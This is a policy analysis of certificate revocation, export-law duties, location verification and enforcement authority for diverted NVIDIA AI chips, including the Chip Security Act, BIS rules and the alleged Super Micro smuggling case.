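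But investigators can't count on chips resurfacing. Baker and colleagues, who study how countries could verify agreements on AI, treat finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking known ones. Their proposed methods include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The reports about DeepSeek similarly came from people who knew about the chips and talked to journalists.

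Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. They point out that covert sites may be hard to detect and that developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run over several sites, while the supply chain has few participants and is easier to monitor. The most useful record of a smuggled chip is therefore one made before the chip disappears.

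### Deterrence

A buyer who expects to lose the use of a chip will pay less for it, and may not buy it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that remote enforcement would discourage diversion, because a diverted chip would stop working or slow down once its approval ended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly says that periodic authorisation would make smuggled hardware less usable over time. Both arguments seem reasonable for chips that need continuing permission to run, but a chip with a revoked certificate can run without permission, so revocation is a much weaker threat to its owner.

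Existing demand also suggests that revocation alone wouldn't deter many private buyers. In mid-2025, traders in China said a server with eight B200 chips, an early Blackwell model, cost more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Buyers were willing to pay this even though NVIDIA couldn't legally repair the chips there. Buyers who forgo NVIDIA's repair service will probably also accept a revoked certificate that has about a 1% chance of affecting them.

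Revocation could deter commercial cloud providers much more than operators of closed private clusters, especially if the providers' customers insist on attestation. That would be useful because smugglers would have fewer places to sell. Avellar and Grunewald argue similarly that verification in general can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. But there is no direct evidence yet on how much revocation would raise the cost of smuggling, and the increase is likely to be small for a closed cluster.

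### Refusal inside the chip

Only the chip itself can reliably enforce revocation in an isolated cluster. The periodic licences described earlier would make it do so, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that they can work even on air-gapped machines, which have no link to outside networks.

Lawful closed clusters could still get licences. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, the owner of air-gapped chips collects their identity numbers and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. An operator with smuggled chips would have to falsify its application and hope the regulator didn't notice.

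In the model's terms, every chip with this feature meets a checking party, because it contains one. Suppose 30% of the computing in a closed cluster came from such chips, and 80% of that stopped when their licences ran out. Licence expiry would then affect 24% of the cluster's computing, compared with about 1% for revocation. These figures are again only illustrative, and the 80% depends on how well the chips resist tampering.

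Most of the evidence for these licences comes from designs, since no maker is known to require them for its AI chips. They also wouldn't apply to most of the smuggled chips already in closed clusters. At CNAS's failure rate of 5% a year, about three-quarters of the chips in such a cluster would still work after five years without repairs. An operator trying to keep up with the leading AI developers would probably want newer chips before then, and those could have the licence requirement built in.

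## Legal duties to check before use or sale

Many companies that could refuse a revoked chip have little reason to do so, but the law could give them one. US export law doesn't appear to require anyone to check a chip's revocation status before using, renting or selling it. It does forbid people to deal in goods they know were exported unlawfully, and a revocation could affect whether they know this.

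### The ban on dealing in smuggled goods

General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, bars anyone from selling, buying, financing, storing, using, transporting or servicing an item covered by the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If somebody smuggles an H100 to China, the ban applies to every later owner who knows it was smuggled. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

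"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. A dealer who strongly suspects that a server is smuggled can't escape the ban by not asking where it came from.

Once the neocloud that found 64 revoked GPUs among its 4,096 knows that somebody diverted them, it can't lawfully keep renting them out or sell them. Even locking them in a storeroom may be unlawful, because the ban also covers storage, so the company should ask BIS for permission before doing much of anything with them. A neocloud that never checked and had no reason for suspicion wouldn't be violating the ban, so the ban gives a nervous company some reason not to check.

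In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been made in breach of US rules, and that using them anywhere in the world could violate General Prohibition Ten. After that guidance, a company that buys these chips can hardly claim it didn't know about the risk. A published revocation might have a similar effect for a single GPU, but it would come from NVIDIA, not from BIS, which enforces the law.

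### Whether a revocation is a red flag

Guidance for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists "red flags", signs that a sale may be headed for a forbidden use or user. Examples include a customer who turns down routine installation and training, and a freight forwarder (a company that only arranges shipping) named as the final destination. A seller may generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the seller must look into it, and should hold off on the sale or go to BIS if the doubt remains. BIS has amended this part of the EAR several times, including in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

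A revocation can reasonably be treated as a red flag, because the list of red flags is only illustrative and few warning signs are as specific as a statement from the maker about the chip being sold. If a dealer has to ask questions about an odd shipping address, they should surely have to ask about a revocation.

On the other side, most red flags concern the customer and the destination, whereas a revocation concerns the chip's past. An identity can also be revoked because its key leaked, which isn't an export violation. If most revocations were for leaked keys, an unexplained revocation wouldn't show a high probability of smuggling.

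A revocation marked "diverted" would almost certainly be a red flag for anyone who saw it, and without a good explanation it might be enough to establish knowledge. If the revocation has no label, the seller probably has to ask NVIDIA for the reason, which is a small burden on a sale worth $25,000. This is another reason for the list to separate diverted chips from leaked keys.

In its guidance, BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. It gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. Failing to seek out new information is different, so a used-hardware dealer who doesn't check NVIDIA's status service because they have never heard of it is not self-blinding.

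A cloud provider that runs attestation but switches off the certificate check, or that leaves eight suspicious servers out of Fleet Intelligence, is in a worse position than the dealer. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that US courts often use as a guide to wilful blindness, the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The provider with the eight servers may well meet both conditions, while the dealer meets neither.

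The answer could change as checking becomes more common. If neoclouds have to run Fleet Intelligence, they will see failed checks in the normal course of business, and ignoring them will look much more like self-blinding. Using a voluntary service can then become close to a legal duty without any new rule. But this is a prediction about how BIS and the courts would reason, since there seems to be no case on a revoked chip.

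### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The newest US rule on AI chips deals with cloud computing. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba were therefore generally legal.

Press accounts of the new rule differ in emphasis. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, wrote that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China must identify their end users. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does demand "robust due diligence" on customers and their owners, but its main instrument is a licence. These parties need one:

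- *Sellers and shippers*, if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.
- *Owners and operators of data centres* that start providing such a volume to those companies after the chips arrive.
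- *Data centres that were already doing so* when the rule came out. They have 90 days to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions later.
- *Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil*, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

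The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. BIS is taking comments until 19 January. It will judge applications for the data-centre licences case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cloud provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites that work together, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together.

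None of this requires a certificate check. Revocation depends on where a chip has been, but the rule is mostly about who uses its computing power. A cloud provider whose GPUs all pass attestation could still break the rule by renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. A provider running 1,000 smuggled GPUs for French customers would not need the data-centre licence, though it would violate General Prohibition Ten if it knew the GPUs were smuggled.

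The rule might still help, because it requires many more licences. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement for the five countries covers transfers within them, so one Malaysian company may need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell H100s to another. BIS could make approval conditional on a check that each chip has not been revoked. It has attached technical tests to chip sales before. When it moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 for exports to China of chips below certain performance limits, one condition was that an independent laboratory test the chips' performance. A revocation check would be cheaper than that test.

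### The Chip Security Act

Congress may go further. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and its supporters have since tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The text has changed a good deal in that time. The later version cited here is Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Michigan congressman offered for the House's NDAA on 28 June 2026.

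| | Cotton's bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory for licence holders with credible information of diversion or tampering | Optional, if the Commerce Department puts them in its final rule |
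| Official record of chips, locations and users | Optional | Optional |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require them |

Huizenga defines the "chip security mechanism" at the centre of the Act as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, which need not be in the chip. Examples include periodic audits at the customer's site, regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and a "ping" test that uses signal delay to check location. Commerce could also approve other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip. Attestation would probably qualify as part of such a method, but Commerce could satisfy the Act with inspections alone.

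The reporting clause is unusually broad. Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) required reports only on credible information that something was wrong. The broader trigger would cover a smuggler who unplugs the chip, but also ordinary faults. If the mechanism checked 100,000 chips every day and failed on one in a thousand, there would be 100 cases a day to explain, so the time allowed for repairs matters.

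The June 2026 text keeps the protection against kill switches, which Cotton's original bill didn't have. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The clause isn't a ban, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. Revoking a certificate seems compatible with the protection, since a revoked chip keeps computing. A compulsory driver check that left revoked chips switched off would be much harder to reconcile with it.

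The June text of the Act also has no provision for revoking a diverted chip's certificate or refusing the chip service. It requires a mechanism for detecting diversion and permits a rule on reporting it. If a ping test placed a Malaysian customer's GPUs in Shenzhen, the company running the test might have to tell BIS, but NVIDIA could leave the certificates valid, and a key-release service would continue to accept them. The optional record would help investigators match chips to certificates, but only if Commerce chose to keep it.

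### Prospects and objections

As of early December 2026 the Act isn't law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July (*LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, Ripon Advance, 2026). On 18 November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described the Act as still under negotiation, with the final text expected in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His support makes it more likely that some chip measure will pass, but the final wording could differ from Huizenga's.

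Supporters argue that verification would let the United States export more freely. The opening section of Cotton's bill suggests that better detection of smuggling could lead to larger and faster shipments to friendly countries. NVIDIA may have fewer technical objections than the industry's public position suggests. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, the company privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were feasible.

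Opponents fear that the chip measures would harm American chip makers, and for this reason Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants a defence bill without them. Huizenga's text partly addresses this worry by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden US competitiveness and foreign chips have become a large enough problem. But a buyer who dislikes American tracking could start looking for another supplier well before Commerce granted a waiver.

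Rehman, by contrast, thinks the Act is too weak. The version she read, which a House committee passed in March 2026, also lists "periodic" audits, and she points out that a company with advance notice can move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive. The replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme suggest this concern is realistic. She also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the President signed Huizenga's text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until late September 2027 to propose regulations and until the end of that year to finish them.

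### Three possible duties on one resale

Neither the EAR nor the Act settles what a seller should have to do about revocation. Suppose a dealer in Singapore offers 64 used H100s to a cloud company in Japan for $1.6 million. NVIDIA revoked four of them last month because smugglers had diverted them, and the dealer has any export licence that the sale needs. Lawmakers could choose among three duties:

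- *Strict.* The dealer must check every chip on the day of the sale and may not sell a revoked one, whatever the dealer knew or believed.
- *Knowledge-based.* The dealer is liable only for selling a chip that it knows, in the EAR's broad sense, somebody diverted. This is roughly the present law.
- *Safe harbour.* The dealer need not check, but if it does and keeps a dated, signed record of a clean result, the law presumes that it didn't know of any diversion. Other evidence can overturn the presumption.

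| What the dealer does | Strict | Knowledge-based | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that four chips are revoked as diverted and sells all 64 | Liable | Almost certainly liable | Almost certainly liable |
| Doesn't check, and nothing looks odd | Liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, but has no presumption to rely on |
| Doesn't check, though the chips came at half price from a supplier who won't explain their origin | Liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
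| Checked two months ago, before the revocation, and doesn't check again | Liable | Probably not liable | Depends on how long a clean result lasts |
| Can't reach NVIDIA's status service and sells anyway | Liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, but has no presumption to rely on |

The strict duty would do most to keep revoked chips off the market, and it is the only one that clearly covers the careless dealer in the second row. Like a hard-fail check, though, it would stop lawful sales during an outage at NVIDIA, and a mistaken revocation would make a chip unsaleable until somebody corrected it. The duty would also need an exception for chips that can't attest, which dishonest dealers would try to use.

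The knowledge-based duty places little burden on honest sellers, but it gives them the same perverse incentive not to check that the neocloud faced. A dealer who checks may learn something that makes an otherwise lawful sale unlawful. A safe harbour gives dealers a reason to check by limiting the liability of those who do.

A safe harbour could easily be too generous, though, because a clean result is weak evidence. Suppose 5% of the used H100s on a market are diverted, and NVIDIA has found and revoked a quarter of those. The chance that a chip with a clean result is diverted is then

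*(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95) ≈ 3.8%*

The check has lowered the risk only from 5% to 3.8%. NVIDIA seems to have revoked no diverted chips so far, and while that remains true, a clean result gives the dealer no information about diversion. If a clean result gave complete protection, smugglers could use the check to pass off chips that NVIDIA hadn't yet caught as legitimate. The presumption should therefore cover only revocation, and a dealer who ignored a suspicious price or a missing sales history should lose the presumption.

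The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses presumptions in a similar way. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out its procedures for the factories that make and package chips. Morrison Foerster explain that these factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can overcome the presumption by an approved route. BIS narrowed those routes in November 2026. It could also presume that a chip marked as diverted is unlawful to sell until the holder shows otherwise, and tighten or relax the rule as it learns how often revocations are wrong.

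It seems best to require a strict check where a seller already needs a BIS licence, because the seller is filling in forms anyway and BIS can deal with outages and exceptions. A safe harbour would suit everyone else, at least until NVIDIA has revoked enough diverted chips for a check to be informative.

### Comparison with sanctions lists

Companies already check customers against government lists, such as the US Treasury's list of those under sanctions and BIS's Entity List. The law doesn't generally require this screening, but under most US sanctions a company can face a civil penalty for unknowingly dealing with a listed person. Banks and exporters therefore screen almost everyone. This suggests that strict liability for selling chips with revoked identities could lead to widespread checking without a separate rule about how to check.

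Screening chips would produce fewer false matches than screening people against a sanctions list, because many people share a name, while a certificate's serial number identifies one chip. But anyone can search a sanctions list without the customer's help, whereas a dealer needs a GPU running in a server to check it properly, and many used GPUs are in boxes. A public list of diverted chips by hardware serial number would allow a quick first check of boxed GPUs, although a smuggler could still put a false label on the box.

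The lists also differ in legal force. A government agency adds names to a sanctions list under powers from Congress, and each listing legally restricts what others may do. NVIDIA is a private company, and its revocation of a certificate has no such effect. If Congress penalized the sale of revoked chips, NVIDIA would in effect decide which sales are illegal, unless a public body reviewed its revocations first.

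### Sellers outside the United States

US law can apply to the Singapore dealer. The EAR cover American goods wherever they are, and also many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which matters because NVIDIA's chips are mostly made in Asia. Morrison Foerster note that in November BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign-made goods rule for advanced chips. The new data-centre controls can also bind a later holder who had no part in the original sale, and putting a chip inside a foreign-made server doesn't exempt it from those controls.

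Some duties also depend on who the buyer is. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence for advanced chips, just as its parent does. A dealer in Singapore would therefore have to check who owns its customer, even if the chips never left South-East Asia.

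Enforcing these duties abroad is harder. American prosecutors can charge a foreign dealer, but they can't arrest one who stays in a country that won't cooperate. BIS can cut the dealer off from American goods, for instance through the Entity List or a denial order. This has little force against a trader in Shenzhen who buys only from smugglers, as do NVIDIA's threats to withhold supply. Such a trader also has a reason to ignore a revocation, because China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets Chinese companies sue those who help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them.

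In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. Singapore or Malaysia might respond by writing a duty to check into their own law. For a resale in Singapore, such a law would probably be more effective than another American rule, because local police and courts could enforce it against local dealers.

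## How sure one can be that a chip was diverted

To revoke a chip's certificate because the chip was diverted, the issuer needs evidence about that particular chip, but most evidence of smuggling concerns a company, a warehouse or a shipment. NVIDIA couldn't at first find 50,000 chips at Megaspeed. If it had revoked their certificates, and its later account of the chips is right, nearly all of the revocations would have been mistakes.

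### What a delay can prove

A delay-based location check uses a *landmark*, a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. At about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, the round trip sets a limit:

*greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2*

Suppose a company has registered a chip in Singapore. If a landmark there gets the chip's reply within 4 ms, it is at most 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms by fibre. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would take 17 ms.

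A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 30 ms, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore behind a busy or indirect connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of internet traffic from Moscow to New York routed through Munich and Helsinki, which travels 11,050 km instead of 7,500. An owner can also add delay on purpose. The test is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving it was diverted. To show that a chip was in Shenzhen, an investigator would need a fast reply to a nearby landmark, perhaps in Hong Kong, and a smuggler can avoid giving one.

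A stricter test would fail more undiverted chips. If the landmark assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light, no smuggler can make a chip seem closer than it is, but IAPS expects that undiverted chips would then often reply too slowly to confirm their location, perhaps more than half the time.

The precision of a location estimate depends heavily on how many landmarks are nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located a rented B200 to within 44 km of its claimed data centre, using 168 internet probes as landmarks after discarding another whose reply was physically impossible for its registered position. It could place an older V100, which had fewer landmarks nearby, only to within 270 km. In another run, with 30 landmarks, the measurements couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a GPU that was supposed to be in Sofia.

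A smuggler could still pass the test by extracting the chip's key and using it to answer from a computer in Singapore. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising a GPU by its physical quirks instead of its key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small experiments.

### CSET's study and the critics

Feldgoise told Tavenner about a 2026 study, done with CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, that compared ways of locating chips. The three researchers assessed whether physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and delay checks, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria.

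The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each of these two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In no scenario did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method, but the simulations can't show how real smugglers would respond. The team recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

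CSET puts the accuracy of delay checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A delay check also can't show who is using a chip. If a forbidden company takes over a GPU in Malaysia without moving it, the GPU will still pass the check.

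Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking isn't feasible at scale, that smugglers can route pings through proxies or disable them, and that honest firms would spend their time reporting false positives. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. That seems inconsistent with what NVIDIA reportedly told Representative Foster in private. However, Foster says the company put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

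A proxy that has to forward the challenge to the real chip slows the reply, which weakens Hoefer's point about proxies. He is right that an owner can switch the checks off. His concern about false positives is the most serious for revocation, because a system can be feasible to build and still be too unreliable to show that a particular chip was diverted.

### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

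An inspector in the building doesn't have to account for network delays, but can be fooled in other ways. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that it had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Press reports identify the manufacturer as Super Micro.

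The defendants allegedly set out thousands of the replica servers for the manufacturer's audit of the buyer in August 2025. According to KEYT, a television station, one auditor was allegedly off-site, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, while a defendant supplied photos and videos of the replicas. Before the Commerce Department inspected in December, surveillance cameras recorded two men who allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas and their boxes.

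One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

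Inspectors who only read stickers would have cleared chips that were already in China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip attest. This would also help with revocation. In the earlier example of a front company that installed only 1,000 of its 4,000 GPUs, inspectors with a list of the purchased chips could identify the missing 3,000, but not whether they were in another warehouse.

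Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They rate this highly effective, whereas CSET's team judged inspection by mail not secure enough. The disagreement would probably matter less if embassy staff tested each chip's key as well as its label. A lawful owner might miss the deadline, so a late chip is a reason to visit the owner.

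### Shipments, sightings, seizures and silence

Shipping records can reveal a smuggling route without identifying the chips on it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because people can forge documents and hide who owns a company. Evidence from physical trackers is harder to dispute. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some high-risk shipments. If a tracker reaches Shenzhen, the servers shipped with it probably did too, unless someone moved them to other boxes first. Investigators would still need the packing list and the maker's records to find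 out which certificates to revoke.

An outside service, such as a key-release service, has the opposite problem. A valid attestation report identifies the chip almost beyond doubt, unless somebody has extracted its key. The chip's location is much less certain, because the service receives only an internet address, which a smuggler can disguise. A lawful GPU in Malaysia might also appear to have a Chinese address if its tenant routes traffic through an office in Shanghai.

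Seized chips give the best evidence of identity, since investigators can power them up and test their keys. But if customs officers stop a shipment in Los Angeles, they have caught only an attempted diversion, because the chips have not yet reached a forbidden place. Revoking those chips also has little point while they are locked in an evidence room. The shipment's paperwork may be more useful, as it could identify earlier shipments to the same buyer.

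For any one chip, silence is the weakest evidence of diversion. The owner may have stored the chip, sold it or taken it off the network, or it may have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing, while CNAS estimated a failure rate of about 5%. At those rates, between 4,500 and 50,000 chips in a fleet of a million would go silent each year from breakdowns alone. It would be much more suspicious if 3,000 chips from one buyer went silent on the same night.

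### False alarms among a million chips

When few chips are diverted, even a good test flags many honest ones. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 chips are diverted, and that a test catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest chips. Anyone using it might then run a second test, equally good and independent of it, on the flagged chips:

| | Diverted chips | Honest chips | Chance that a flagged chip is diverted |
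|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10,000 | 990,000 | |
| Flagged by one test | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Flagged by both tests | 9,025 | 99 | 98.9% |

After one test, a flagged chip is slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a diverted chip. The second test removes nearly all the false alarms but raises the number of diverted chips missed from 500 to 975.

These results depend heavily on the share of chips that are diverted. With one test, the chance that a flagged chip is diverted is about 9% if one chip in 1,000 is diverted, and about 91% if one in ten is. Nobody knows the true share, and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power is more than five times the bottom. Investigators can improve their odds by first testing chips that went through a suspicious reseller.

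The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If honest chips failed half the time, as IAPS fears for a strict delay test, fewer than 2% of the flagged chips would be diverted. Acting on any single failure of a daily test would also be a mistake, because with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each day, about 97% of honest chips would fail at least once in a year.

### When two tests share a mistake

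The 98.9% figure holds only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, and they often won't. One example is the memory repair described earlier, which can make an honest Hopper GPU fail attestation. NVIDIA makes the repair to avoid unnecessary returns. It lists five driver versions with which the failure might happen and says the failure doesn't indicate a security problem. The remedy is to install version 550.127.05 or later.

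Anyone who reran the check with the old driver would get the same failure, however many times they tried. Two delay checks can share a mistake in the same way if both landmarks reach the chip through one congested cable. The table keeps the second test's detection rate at 95% and varies how often an honest chip that failed the first test also fails the second:

| Honest chips that fail again | Honest chips flagged by both | Chance that a flagged chip is diverted |
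|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 65% |
| 100% | 9,900 | 48% |

Combining different kinds of evidence is therefore better than repeating one kind. A slow reply and a forged delivery receipt are unlikely to have the same innocent cause. However, a delay check and an attestation check both rely on the chip's key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could pass both.

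### Evidence for an inquiry, a hold or a revocation

How sure the issuer should be depends on the harm a mistake would do. If wrongly revoking an honest chip is 20 times as bad as failing to revoke a diverted one, the issuer should revoke only when it is more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure. A chip's failure on both independent tests would meet that standard, but not if even 10% of honest chips failed both. The ratio could well be higher than 20, because revocation currently does little to the holder of a diverted chip and could drive away an honest cloud provider's customers. An inquiry needs much less evidence, since the owner may only have to answer a few emails. A hold, which the issuer can lift, needs more evidence than an inquiry but less than a revocation.

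These grades are a judgement about what each kind of evidence could justify by itself:

| Evidence | Innocent explanation or likely error | Could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply, failed attestation or silence | Network fault, old driver or broken chip | Inquiry |
| Suspicious shipping records | Clerical error, or the records concern other chips | Inquiry |
| Outside service sees the chip at a Chinese address | Tenant's traffic passes through China | Inquiry |
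| Chip missing at an inspection, and the owner can't account for it | Poor records or another warehouse | Hold |
| Fast reply to a landmark in a forbidden country | Landmark's registered position is wrong | Hold |
| Tracker or serial number found in a forbidden country and matched to the maker's records | Somebody moved the tracker or copied the label | Hold |
| Investigators test the chip's key in a forbidden country and find no export licence | Licence missing from the records | Permanent revocation |

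Evidence in the "hold" rows could also support permanent revocation if two different kinds of evidence agreed and the owner had been given a chance to explain. The licence check matters because the United States has approved some chip sales to China, so a chip's presence there doesn't prove that it was diverted.

Even a criminal conviction may leave it unclear which chips were diverted. Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that the smuggling scheme existed, but it doesn't show which of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of 2025. To permanently revoke the identities of the GPUs in those servers, NVIDIA would need sales records, shipping papers or the defendants' messages to link each GPU to a server sent to China.

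## Who may order a revocation

Even when the evidence against a particular chip is strong, someone needs the authority to act on it. When the police want to freeze a suspect's bank account, detectives gather the evidence, a judge signs an order, and the bank blocks the account. Revoking a chip's certificate involves three similar powers:

- *Finding* that somebody diverted the chip.
- *Ordering* the revocation.
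- *Signing* the list or status answer that puts it into effect.

The power to order a revocation is technically separate from the power to sign it. A verifier can check who signed a status answer but not whether anyone ordered it. Whoever holds the signing key can therefore revoke a chip without an order, and a government without the key has to persuade or compel the holder to revoke the chip.

### The signing power

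NVIDIA has the signing power for its own GPUs. In the example in its OCSP documentation, it runs both the server that signs the status answer and the authority that certifies the server. NVIDIA says it also manages the root authority for its switch trays and keeps the authority below the root at its headquarters. The headquarters are in California, within reach of American courts.

NVIDIA can also cut off a chip without signing a "revoked" response. By default, its verifier accepts only a "good" response, so an "unknown" response, or none, has much the same effect. Rules about who may order a revocation would be easy to evade if they didn't also cover a refusal to respond.

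NVIDIA publishes certificate policies for its device identities and has a page for reporting issues. A certificate policy normally sets out the grounds for revocation and who may request one. If those grounds include leaked keys and faulty certificates but not breaches of export rules, the maker would have to amend the policy before revoking a diverted chip that is genuine and secure. But a maker that writes its own policy can usually rewrite it, so the policy gives the chip's owner little protection.

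### Six candidates

The table shows how far each candidate's powers seem to reach today.

| Candidate | Find diversion | Order revocation | Sign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Partly, from sales records and Fleet Intelligence | Needs no order | Yes |
| BIS | Yes, through investigations and inspections | No clear power | No |
| US court | Yes, if someone brings a case | Perhaps | No |
| Host country's government | Yes, on its own territory | Only through NVIDIA's local business | No |
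| International body | None exists for this | No | No |
| Several parties jointly | Depends on the members | Only by agreement or new law | Would need a new system |

NVIDIA could act fastest, perhaps within hours of getting good evidence. But it has a conflict of interest, since the chips' owner may be a customer it wants to keep, and every revocation would be an admission that its chips had been diverted. It could also misuse the power commercially, for instance against a cloud provider that was switching to a rival's chips. The owner would have no independent body to complain to.

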